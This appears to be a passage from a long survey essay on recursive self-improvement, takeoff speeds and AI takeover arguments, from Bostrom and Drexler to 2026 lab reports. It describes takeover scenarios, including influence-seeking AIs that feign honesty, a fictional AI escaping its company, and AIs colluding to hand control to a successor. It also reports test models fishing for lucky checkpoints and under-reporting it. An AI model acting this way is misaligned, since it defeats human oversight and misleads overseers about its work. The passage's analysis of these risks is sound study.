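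These calculations assume that the follower cannot copy the leader. Bostrom accepted that copying usually helps those behind, but compared them to racing cyclists, who lose the shelter of the riders in front if they fall too far back. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees for a competitor to hire or bribe. The gaps in the table partly support his view, since in many of these races the side that was behind took months or years to catch up even with the help of espionage and published research. But a rival can copy software much more quickly than it can build a missile, and Bostrom admitted he had no clear figures for typical gaps between large software projects.

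Robin Hanson read the book in 2014 and thought it had left out the main difficulty, which was explaining how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could improve software faster than everyone else combined, when everyone else was already trying as hard as they could. If better tools help people make still better tools, he reasoned, people outside the project should benefit from this too.

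Hanson pointed to Bostrom's graph, in which the AI's ability climbs past two flat lines, one for a single person and one for all of humanity. He inferred that the project building the AI was keeping its innovations to itself and that everyone else's tools were hardly improving. But the lines are flat because Bostrom fixed them at present-day levels, so an AI that crosses the upper line has only matched the humanity of 2014. By the time it does, the rest of the world might have AIs almost as good, and the graph does not show how far ahead of them the leader is.

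Hanson also imagined someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry and waves it in the town square until everyone bows down. Real industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson thought superintelligence would too. Bostrom allowed for that possibility, writing that a system with many parts that need careful tuning would probably take a large project. But if a seed AI depended only on getting a few basic principles right, he wrote, a small team or even one person might build it. Hanson and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement in 2008, about whether intelligence consists of a few big ideas or many small ones.

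Hoffman adds that self-improvement gives an AI a lasting lead only if it is the fastest way to improve. An AI might do better by selling its work and buying what it needs, in which case its progress would depend on the rest of the economy. In one of his examples, an AI designs its own software but has to buy its hardware, and the two are equally important, so it does best to spend half its effort earning money. The AI could still build a lead by keeping its software secret, but it would trade with others for a long time before it could rule the world.

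### From a lead to control of the world

Bostrom did not think that everyone with a decisive advantage would use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and might have been able to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Some prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a first strike. In 1946 the US government instead offered to give up its monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused, and no singleton formed.

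Bostrom listed several reasons why people might hold back from a takeover, including confusion, moral rules, coordination problems and cost. Another is that people value additional wealth less the more they have. Few would stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. An AI might value every extra unit of resources as much as the last. Such an AI would accept the first bet if the odds were slightly better than even, and it might gamble on a takeover that any human government would consider reckless.

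An AI need not have goals like that, since the orthogonality thesis allows it to have goals that are easily satisfied or that put great weight on avoiding risk. So a machine could be general, improve itself and get far ahead of all its rivals without trying to rule anyone. It might also obey its owners. Bostrom usually describes whoever might gain a decisive advantage as a "project", which includes the people as well as the machine, and he asks how many people's wishes would shape the AI's design. If a government owns the project and the machine obeys it, that government becomes the singleton.

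## Later arguments over whether the danger needs a single self-improving agent, 2016–2025

Bostrom's scenario requires a single system with lasting goals, rapid self-improvement and a lead that rivals cannot close. From about 2016, other writers asked whether AI would still be dangerous without one or more of these properties, and most thought it would. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that he could cut almost any point from his talk and some risk would remain, because each one only made the situation a little worse. If he is right, showing that nobody will ever build a seed AI would give people a reason to worry less, but not to stop worrying.

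### A pool of services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" as an alternative to a single AGI. He had popularised the molecular nanotechnology that appears in many takeover scenarios, and later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) collected documents he had been sharing since December 2016. He thought writers on AI risk were still picturing a mind, while AI developers were producing more and more programs that each perform a service, his term for a job done for a client.

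One of Drexler's main examples is translation. A superhuman translator might need a deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, because people write about all of them. But each job is limited to turning one text into another. A translator trained for quality and efficiency would work on the current text and have no reason to pursue longer-term goals. Drexler argued that, by Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, even a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one page. Trying to acquire resources or avoid shutdown would only make the translator worse at its job.

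Drexler kept recursive improvement but made it a property of research and development. His argument goes like this:

1. Suppose that advances in AI make it possible to automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI make it possible to automate those parts too.

AI would then speed up AI research, which would produce better AI, without any machine rewriting itself. One service might search for better network designs while others designed chips or wrote tests, and none would have to be good at everything. Drexler thought a self-modifying agent might be a product of this process but had no natural role within it. Calling the whole process one AI would not make the work inside it any simpler. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, also discusses recursive self-improvement in terms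 of AI accelerating AI research.

Self-driving cars show why an improving system need not improve itself. A human driver learns mostly from personal experience, but a manufacturer can collect data from its whole fleet, train a better program, test it and send it to every car. A thousand cars gather a thousand days of driving experience in one day. A car that learned only from its own trips could not compete, and the cars on the road need not be learning at all. Drexler observed that we call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for being competent. He thought confusing these two meanings had led people to assume that a highly capable machine must keep changing.

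Drexler's use of "AGI" shows how far its meaning had shifted by then. He wrote that AGI "is taken to imply AI agents" that could improve themselves to a superintelligent level and perhaps gain great power to influence the world, and he presented this strategic-actor sense as the common one. But he also wrote that "comprehensive" in the name of his own proposal was effectively equivalent to "general" in AGI. He therefore proposed the same range of abilities without the agent, and he kept the phrase "AGI agent" for the machine he considered unnecessary.

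### Could the services add up to an agent?

Drexler reported that people discussing AI safety widely assumed that a collection of very capable AIs would act as one agent. Part of the case for this assumption is the theorem behind Omohundro's argument, that an agent with consistent preferences must act as if it were maximising a utility function. Drexler replied that the theorem's condition is easy to meet. A program that acts only once cannot act inconsistently, so it meets the condition whatever it does, and so does a program that never acts.

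A group of consistent agents will not necessarily behave like a single agent. There is no standard way to combine several utility functions into one, and rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Designers can use this by having one service propose plans and another look for faults in them. If both are fixed programs that cannot adapt to each other, they cannot collude. Users can also choose which service to consult, which they could not do with a single agent.

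This is a good answer to the claim that services must form an agent, but it doesn't show how often they would. Drexler conceded that people could combine services into any kind of agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it, as it did in evolution. He saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He thought that people would probably build AGI agents unless someone prevented it, because so many wanted to, and he hoped that advanced services would by then be available to keep the agents in check.

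He found it especially hard to deal with people who deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible. This counts against his claim that AGI agents offer "no compelling value". A machine that looks for opportunities and acts on them unsupervised might well appeal more to someone who wants to get rich than a long list of services would.

Developers in 2026 mostly train their models centrally and release them in fixed versions, as Drexler described. But he expected broad ability to come mainly from combining specialised components, whereas a single language model can now translate a letter, write a program and plan a holiday. His safety argument still partly holds, because it depends more on the limits of each task than on how much the system knows. An agent that books a flight and stops is still a service in his sense, but an agent that runs a business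 for years is much less like one.

### A takeoff that the economy would notice

Christiano dropped the assumption that one system would suddenly jump ahead. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will usually build it first. A slightly worse version of a world-transforming machine would also change the world a great deal. In a short companion post, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he wrote that the disagreement was about "what happens before we build powerful AGI". He expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, so the first powerful AGI would face rivals that were nearly as good. He used "AGI" for a late stage of continuous improvement, whereas Yudkowsky expected an abrupt jump in capability.

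Christiano also gave a testable definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. AI Impacts, a research group, quotes this definition alongside Bostrom's categories. "Complete" means that the four-year period must end before the one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, any one-year doubling would be part of a four-year period in which output at least doubled, provided the economy did not shrink in the other three years.

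The table shows two invented paths from ordinary growth of 3% a year.

| Year | Growth if the rate doubles each year | Growth if the rate quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 6% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 48% |
| 4 | 24% | 192% |
| 5 | 48% | |
| 6 | 96% | |
| 7 | 192% | |

If the growth rate doubles each year, the takeoff is slow, because output grows about 2.2-fold over years 2 to 5, before any one-year doubling begins. If the rate quadruples each year, the takeoff is fast, because the economy more than doubles in year 4 after growing only about 76% over the previous four years, including a year of 3% growth before the table starts. Even the slow takeoff lasts only about six years. Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, but he was measuring the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, not economic growth.

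An economic definition is convenient because statisticians already measure world output, but output is a poor measure of who has power. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died, in which case there would be no economic warning. Output could also lag behind ability because companies are slow to adopt AI or laws keep them from using it. If superintelligence arrived only a few years after the first really useful systems, there might be no time for a four-year doubling of output, even if many companies had made steady progress together. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore doesn't require one project to get far ahead of the others.

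Christiano also answered Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so they are little evidence of how good a slightly less capable brain could have been at it. When evolution began to favour related abilities in our ancestors, progress could be quick because it had not selected for them before. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, which should leave fewer large gains to find all at once. This argument is persuasive for abilities that customers pay for, but less so for abilities that nobody is trying to improve or even measuring, which could still appear unexpectedly.

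Christiano still gave fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary of his later debate with Yudkowsky.

### Losing control without a takeover by one machine

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, explained why a gradual takeoff might not give people enough time to correct their mistakes. He thought the usual image of a powerful, malicious AI surprising its makers and quickly gaining a decisive advantage was probably wrong, and he offered two other stories.

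The first is about measurement. If you want to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and see which ones work. If you want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, trial and error is little use, because you can't quickly measure whether you succeeded. Machine learning makes people much better at the first kind of task, and Christiano feared that it would widen the gap between their ability to do the first and their ability to do the second. Police forces could use AI to reduce reported crime, and eventually the easiest way to do that would be to suppress complaints. Companies would raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would notice and fix some of these problems, but the fixes would increasingly depend on AI that was also pursuing measurable targets.

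In this story, humans gradually lose control without anyone taking over, much as shareholders can lose control of a company they still own. People get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. States that try to slow down fall behind.

In the second story, some AIs do have aims of their own. Training tries out a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence and understands its situation will score well too, because doing a good job is the best way to be given more responsibility. Rewarding systems that seem honest and helpful doesn't solve this, since seeming honest and helpful then becomes the best way to gain influence. Such systems might behave well for years, until a war or a natural disaster gave them a chance. Some would fail or rebel, putting more strain on the rest, and people might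 find that they could no longer run the world without these systems.

Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce systems like this. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to pretend. He found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and he gave reasons for this view but no measurements.

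Neither story requires a single system or a machine that improves itself, although Christiano thought rapid progress would make both outcomes worse. He wrote that the concern about influence-seeking applies whether the reasoning takes place in one computer or in "a whole economy of interacting agents". He added that if takeoff were fast enough, similar failures might happen inside one laboratory.

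*What failure looks like* doesn't use the word "AGI", but its machines are closest to AGI in the economic sense. The older argument treated a machine that could replace an accountant as a harmless stage on the way to something dangerous. In *What failure looks like*, the danger comes from replacing millions of accountants, police officers and civil servants. Its stories depend on people handing over a great deal of work and being unable to take it back when something goes wrong, but they don't assume that a machine that is good at its job will soon redesign itself.

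### Degrees of agency and many copies

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo restated the case for concern in a series of essays, *AGI Safety from First Principles*, with modern machine learning in mind. He defined AGI as a system that does well on a wide range of cognitive tasks, mainly by applying what it has learned to new ones. This modest definition doesn't assume that the system pursues its own goals or improves itself. He argued separately for those claims and the rest of his case.

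Ngo treated agency as a matter of degree and broke it into several traits, including planning, choosing actions for their consequences, and having goals that concern large-scale outcomes. A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another. A chess program plans many moves ahead but has no goals beyond the board, and an automated accountant might plan a client's taxes ten years ahead without having any plans for the wider world. It is therefore more useful to ask which traits training will strengthen, and how far, than to ask whether a system is a tool or an agent.

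Ngo also considered many copies of one system working together, which he called a collective AGI. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it once, so whoever has enough computers to train an AGI can probably run many copies of it. Even if each copy were no better than a good accountant, a hundred thousand working together could do things no accountant can. Copies can gain power this way without modifying themselves, though they would still need a reason to use it against people's wishes.

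Copies also blur the line between one agent and many. They would share the same training and probably have similar goals, so a copy assigned to criticise another's plan might have the same blind spots. Drexler's safeguards work best when the services come from different sources.

Ngo wrote in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles* that he did not want the argument to depend on a takeoff of less than a month. He thought a takeoff of less than a decade was fairly plausible, and that whether it took closer to a month or ten years made little difference to his case. His conclusion is therefore harder to refute by showing that progress is gradual. But ten years would give people much more time than a month to test systems and agree on rules, so the size of the risk could still depend heavily on the speed.

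### MIRI after deep learning

By 2021 MIRI's writers had also changed their minds about how AGI would arrive. In online conversations with Ngo, Christiano and others that year, Yudkowsky wrote that he could now imagine developers scaling up a system until it was somewhat beyond human level without recursive self-improvement. When he argued with Hanson in 2008, he had thought such fast gains would require self-improvement or something like it. He was unpleasantly surprised that such a simple design could produce general abilities and that adding computing power improved it so much.

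He still expected self-improvement to matter later, but he no longer thought that people needed it to build the first dangerous machine. He was confident that a mind well above John von Neumann's level, with access to its own code, could improve itself to superintelligence. He thought a less capable mind might manage it too, but the less capable the mind, the less sure he was.

Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, and his colleague Rob Bensinger defended the Institute's record in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022). They wrote that MIRI's old writings answered people who thought AGI was impossible or would never be much better than humans, and that self-improvement was a simple way to show these people were wrong. They said the important conclusion was always that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rapidly leave humans far behind, not "expect seed AI".

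They did acknowledge one large change, which was that people might "fumble their way" to an AGI that could do extraordinary things before it did much to improve itself. A huge, messy network might work out how to build nanotechnology before it understood its own workings. In 2003, when no approach to AI was working well, it had seemed reasonable to think that people would first have to understand intelligence, and could then build something small and clean that would take over improving itself. Soares had put the chance of deep learning leading all the way to AGI at only 10–40% in January 2015, and accepted that MIRI had been slow to see how far it might go.

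A reader objected that this account omitted the Institute's intention to build a seed AI. As late as 2011, Yudkowsky had jokingly called the Institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". The Institute's plans of 2000 and Yudkowsky's recollection in 2021 both show that the reader was right. Self-improvement may also have been a useful argument against sceptics, but the Institute did plan to build an AI that could improve itself.

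Soares and Bensinger also claimed that events had confirmed the argument. They cited AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass human level in a game with fixed rules, where it can play itself millions of times. Many scientific experiments have no such shortcut, so AlphaZero is weaker evidence that an AGI would soon surpass human scientists.

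### Christiano's objection and the remaining threshold

Christiano replied in a comment under Soares and Bensinger's post that they had missed the main disagreement. He wrote that improving AI is one of many tasks people do, so AI should become superhuman at it at roughly the same time as it does at other work. His rough guess was that AI would already be superhuman at 15% to 60% of tasks by then. AI would help with research as other tools do, and companies could share the resulting improvements as they share new methods today. By the time AI had doubled the pace of AI research, he expected similar systems to produce at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields, with a middle estimate of about $1 trillion.

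He also doubted that there would be a special moment when $k$, the number of further improvements that each improvement triggers, passed 1. In his view, AI progress was already leading to more AI progress, with people as part of the loop, and this would continue at a gradually increasing speed. He thought Yudkowsky's old idea of a "codic cortex" had held up poorly too, because programs that write code were learning to use much the same styles and tools as people.

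Soares answered that his view did not depend on self-improvement. He expected AI to cross some threshold, as humans did and chimpanzees did not, which might or might not be the threshold for self-improvement. He guessed that he, Yudkowsky, or both had conflated these thresholds in the past, and he apologised for the confusion. He still thought some self-modification would probably play a part.

This exchange shows that MIRI had come to see self-improvement as one route among several, but still assumed a sudden gain in ability from some cause. Replies under the post supported that assumption by arguing that scientific ideas often come together all at once, and that humans needed no separate evolution for physics, biology and economics. An AI that can do one science, on this argument, may soon be able to do them all. This is a reason to expect ability in many sciences to arrive together, but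 it doesn't show that the first such AI will be far better than people at any of them, or far ahead of other AIs.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, follows the newer view. He argues that an AGI's abilities need not stop at the human level, and that a sufficiently intelligent one with an internet connection could find a way to overwhelming power, perhaps by ordering custom DNA and using the proteins it codes for to start building nanotechnology. People would have to get its goals right on the first attempt where failure could kill them. He expects rapid gains in ability, but these arguments don't require the machine to rewrite itself. In the title, "AGI" means a machine that is already intelligent enough to be dangerous.

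He also dismisses the hope of playing AIs off against one another, because sufficiently intelligent agents could probably reason about each other's code and act as one. Drexler had disputed this assumption. The assumption is plausible for agents that have lasting goals and can adapt to each other, but less so for a fixed program that checks one plan and stops.

### Why the 2025 book is about superintelligence

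In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use "it" to mean superintelligence, a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and at almost every way of steering events towards a goal. This makes the title easier to defend than if "it" meant AGI. A machine that passed Muehlhauser's vocational exams might well count as AGI, and it is far from obvious that everyone would die if somebody built one. But Yudkowsky and Soares then also have to argue that developers who are trying to make a better worker will end up with a superintelligence.

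The book's main story suggests that self-improvement is no longer essential to the danger. An AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it and gains power while it is still short of superintelligence. It delays making itself much more intelligent because, like its makers, it cannot be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. Two of Omohundro's drives conflict here, since Sable puts off improving itself in order to protect its goals.

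Clara Collier, reviewing the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it included too little about the intelligence explosion. Collier thought the argument still needed a sudden leap, because if AI improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems before they face one that could kill them. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the case doesn't rely on such a leap, because however gradual progress is, there will be a first time that people have to trust an AI that could overpower them, and they cannot rehearse it safely.

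Harms is right that a first dangerous system will come if AI keeps improving, but Collier's point affects how likely people are to survive it. If the last harmless system is nearly the same as the first dangerous one, tests on it should reveal a good deal, though a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then. If the two are very different, the tests may reveal almost nothing. The risk could be serious either way, but "everyone dies" is a much stronger claim and harder to defend without the sudden leap.

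## Self-improvement as the work of whole laboratories, 2021–2026

Yudkowsky's seed AI was meant to improve itself by reading its own program and rewriting any part it could make better. AI companies now use AI to improve AI on a large scale, but none has shown a machine that improves itself in this way. Their models are trained networks, which nobody can read like a program, and building a better model takes experiments, data, chips and staff. What improved itself in 2026, if anything did, was a whole laboratory, where AI models did a growing share of the work.

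### Programs people write and networks people train

Karnofsky illustrated the difference in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) with two chess programs. Deep Blue followed rules that people had written. In his simplified version, one rule adds 9 points for capturing the opponent's queen, and a programmer who thinks queens matter more can change the 9 to a 10. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, at first with random moves. After each game, its training program slightly adjusted the weights, which are numbers that give the strengths of the connections in a network. After a very large number of games, the network could judge from a position which side was likely to win. AlphaZero consists mostly of a vast set of these weights and has no rule about queens that anyone could look up.

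Seed AI was meant to be more like Deep Blue in this respect. It would know what each part of its program was for, so it could improve one part after another at a computer's speed. An AI that looks at its own weights is more like a neurosurgeon. Researchers have worked out what some parts of neural networks do, but nobody understands every part of a large one. The AI could easily change a weight, but it would usually have to run the altered network to find out what the change did.

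AI development still involves ordinary code that AIs can read and rewrite, including the program that does the training. But a change to the training program has no effect until someone trains a network with it. A small test might take hours, and a full-sized model can take months and an enormous number of chips. In Yudkowsky's loop, a mind thinks better as soon as it finds an improvement, but a present-day laboratory has to wait a long time for the improved model.

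The result is also a new network. Yudkowsky wrote that in a seed AI "C" optimises "C", but a model that improves a training program helps to make D. This process is closer to Good's machine that designs better machines, and it weakens some of the old reasoning about goals. Omohundro's chess robot could study its own workings before changing them and make sure it would still want to play chess. A model that helps to train its successor has no reliable way to read the successor's goals, the same problem that made Sable hold back in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

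### Automating research instead of building an agent

Karnofsky asked what kind of AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and he thought automating research would be enough. He called such AI PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It has to do everything people now do to speed up science and technology, but it can be one system or a collection. Some AIs might write papers or design factories while others checked the work and "manager" AIs assigned it, much as in Drexler's pool of services. In 2012 Karnofsky had taken the Institute's "AGI" to mean a vastly intelligent computer that reshapes the world to suit its utility function. Now he hoped to clear the debate over AGI of "unnecessary baggage", because something narrower than AGI would be enough to transform the world.

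His feedback loop depends on the number of AIs as much as on their intelligence. More AIs have more ideas, including ideas for making more and better AIs, which then have more ideas of their own. He expected that progress could be explosive even if the AIs were only as good as people at making more AIs. They might also edit their own minds and set off an intelligence explosion, but his argument doesn't require it.

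PASTA could still be dangerous. During training, an AI might succeed whenever it gains control of more electric power, because advancing technology or making money often has that effect. It might then start to pursue electric power for its own sake, and its makers might not notice the difference until it was quite powerful. Karnofsky also imagined conflict among several PASTA systems with different goals, so he did not assume that one would rule.

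Two months later, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of research. By the formula in Gwern's essay, if people still do the part that used to take 1% of the time, research can go at most 100 times as fast. That would still be an explosion by any ordinary standard. But at 90% the limit is tenfold, and at 50% it is twofold, so a laboratory can automate half of its work without a transformative speedup.

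Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a computer model of the loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). The model's main quantity is "effective compute", the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of the economy's mental work, including research on chips and algorithms. Both then improve faster, which makes effective compute grow faster too. The tasks that AI cannot yet do slow this growth, because they limit what it can achieve with the others.

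Davidson measured takeoff from the point where AI could do 20% of this mental work to the point where it could do all of it. His central guess was that doing all of it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing 20%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts recent growth in effective training compute at over tenfold a year. At exactly tenfold, takeoff would last four years without feedback. Davidson's median, which used his own growth rates and included the feedback, was about three years. His model ends with AGI in roughly the economic sense, and it produces a fairly fast takeoff without assuming that any agent is trying to bring one about.

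*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, tells a similar story month by month. In early 2026 the fictional company OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without its AIs. By September 2027 hundreds of thousands of copies of a model called Agent-4 make about a year's progress every week, though a shortage of chips for experiments slows them.

Something like seed AI appears only near the end of the scenario, when Agent-4 understands its own network well enough to rebuild it on a more orderly plan. In one of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs then strike a deal and hand over control to a common successor. Yudkowsky had expected both a self-understanding machine and a single ruler to result from one program's work on itself. In the scenario, the machine is instead built by a company full of researchers and copied models, and the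 single ruler results from a bargain between rivals.

### How high the returns have to be

Daniel Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), ask whether progress could run away with a fixed number of chips, through better algorithms and data alone. The condition is fairly easy to derive. Let $S$ be the quality of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given stock of chips can do, and let $R$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. A common model of research, in its simplest form, is

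$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,R\,S^{-\beta}$$

Here $a$ is a constant, and $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find as software improves. The returns to research are $r = 1/\beta$, which is roughly how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the model takes the effort to be proportional to the quality of the software. With suitable units we can replace $R$ by $S$, which gives

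$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,S^{1-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises as software improves if $\beta$ is below 1, so the condition for a runaway is

$$r > 1$$

Bostrom's equation never fixed a unit of intelligence, but this model uses the amount of work that the AIs can do. The condition has the same role as Yudkowsky's $k$, but the model also gives the speed. The table assumes that the first doubling takes three months and that software stays far from its physical limits.

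| Returns $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 4,500 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6.2 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | Under 8 months |

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. Because the range includes values both below and above 1, it leaves open whether growth would slow down or speed up. Davidson and Houlden also allow for the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. They guess there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Ho and Whitfill,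 of the research group Epoch AI, think the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise, and they want more experiments.

The step that replaces $R$ by $S$ is especially doubtful. If the number of chips is fixed, twice as many AI researchers have to share the same machines for their experiments, so they may not produce twice as much research. If effort grows only with the square root of $S$, the growth rate is proportional to $S^{1/2-\beta}$, and $r$ has to exceed 2 for a runaway. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of $r$ is above the original threshold but not above 2.

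*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also allows for growth in the number of chips. The computing power for running AIs grows about 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of it can run about ten times as many AIs of a given ability as a year earlier. Together, these two trends would allow the "AI population" to grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. At those rates, AIs that did a hundredth as much research as people would catch up in about 17 months. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could fit into a decade, though with less progress in fields such as drug development, where experiments are slow. The same reservation applies to AI research, because training a large network is also a slow and expensive experiment.

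### What the companies reported in 2026

Toner, Beers and colleagues note in their workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, that some observers see the use of AI in AI laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software. The companies' own figures for 2026 are consistent with both views.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. Some components were being automated, but people were still involved.

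Yet AI made 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes by September. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reconciles the two findings by noting that only 11.9% of the proposed changes counted as autonomous, meaning the AI needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1%, people still set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

The 88.1% is a rough measure. A change that took three short messages counts the same as one that an engineer largely rewrote, and even an "autonomous" change may start with a person's request. Even if AI writes nearly all the code, the whole process may not speed up much. If coding takes a fifth of the time from idea to finished model, and AI cuts that part by 90%, the process goes only 22% faster. Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026, found that reviewing the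 code had become a bottleneck.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in an interview on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI now helps to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs, but that Kavukcuoglu did not go so far as to say the loop runs on its own.

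Argon was one of those four models, so the interview and the safety report are hard to reconcile, at least for Argon. Part of the difference may be that Kavukcuoglu uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to include AI that helps with debugging, even if it saves very little time. AI could also make a real contribution without visibly speeding up progress, because progress might otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find. A run of quick releases does not settle the matter, because that would require comparing Google's progress with what the same staff and chips could achieve without AI.

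OpenAI and Anthropic described a larger role for their models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Post-training turns a network with broad knowledge into a useful assistant. Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of the directional decisions in the work it gave Claude. But it said that Claude handled incremental work between major changes of approach, and that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened. A few decisions may account for most of the progress, so the small percentage made by people could still be the important ones.

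Outside tests may not settle this question soon. In a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Asking AI to match a human discovery

Epoch AI tested the creative part of the work directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of time on a graphics chip, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

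Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over a strong starting point, but it made training much slower. After Owen and Bye adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that broke the rules, 15% remained, which seemed to come from methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

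Both models also reran nearly identical training runs, so that a useless method would sometimes look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to check every one, which would use up some of the time the AI saves. The problem would be worse in a long chain of automated improvements, because each round would build on results that might be noise.

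Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the method, without citing its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty.

This result comes from one task and one comparison, and the comparison is harsh because people publish the methods that worked. A human researcher given 3,000 chip-hours and told to invent something would often fail. The result is good evidence that these models could not reliably replace a successful researcher in mid-2026, but weaker evidence of how they compare with an average one.

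AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws a similar conclusion from two case studies, but notes that agents make progress where success is easy to verify. In much of AI research success is not easy to verify, because someone first has to decide what would count as a good answer.

### Where this falls on Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky's 2002 scale of how much an AI contributes to its own development has four epochs. Google's findings and Epoch AI's experiment fit the third, in which the AI does a significant share of the work but people's creativity produces nearly all the progress. Google's finding of no significant acceleration also resembles the second, in which the AI helps too little to speed up the work noticeably. Anthropic's remark about directional decisions, taken at face value, suggests the fourth, in which people and AI make roughly the same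 kinds of improvement.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI has automated each one on a scale from 0 to 5, which shows much of this unevenness that a single number would hide. This is more practical than Yudkowsky's list, because a forecaster can see which tasks slow down the rest. It also fits what happened, since AI has automated writing code far more than choosing research questions.

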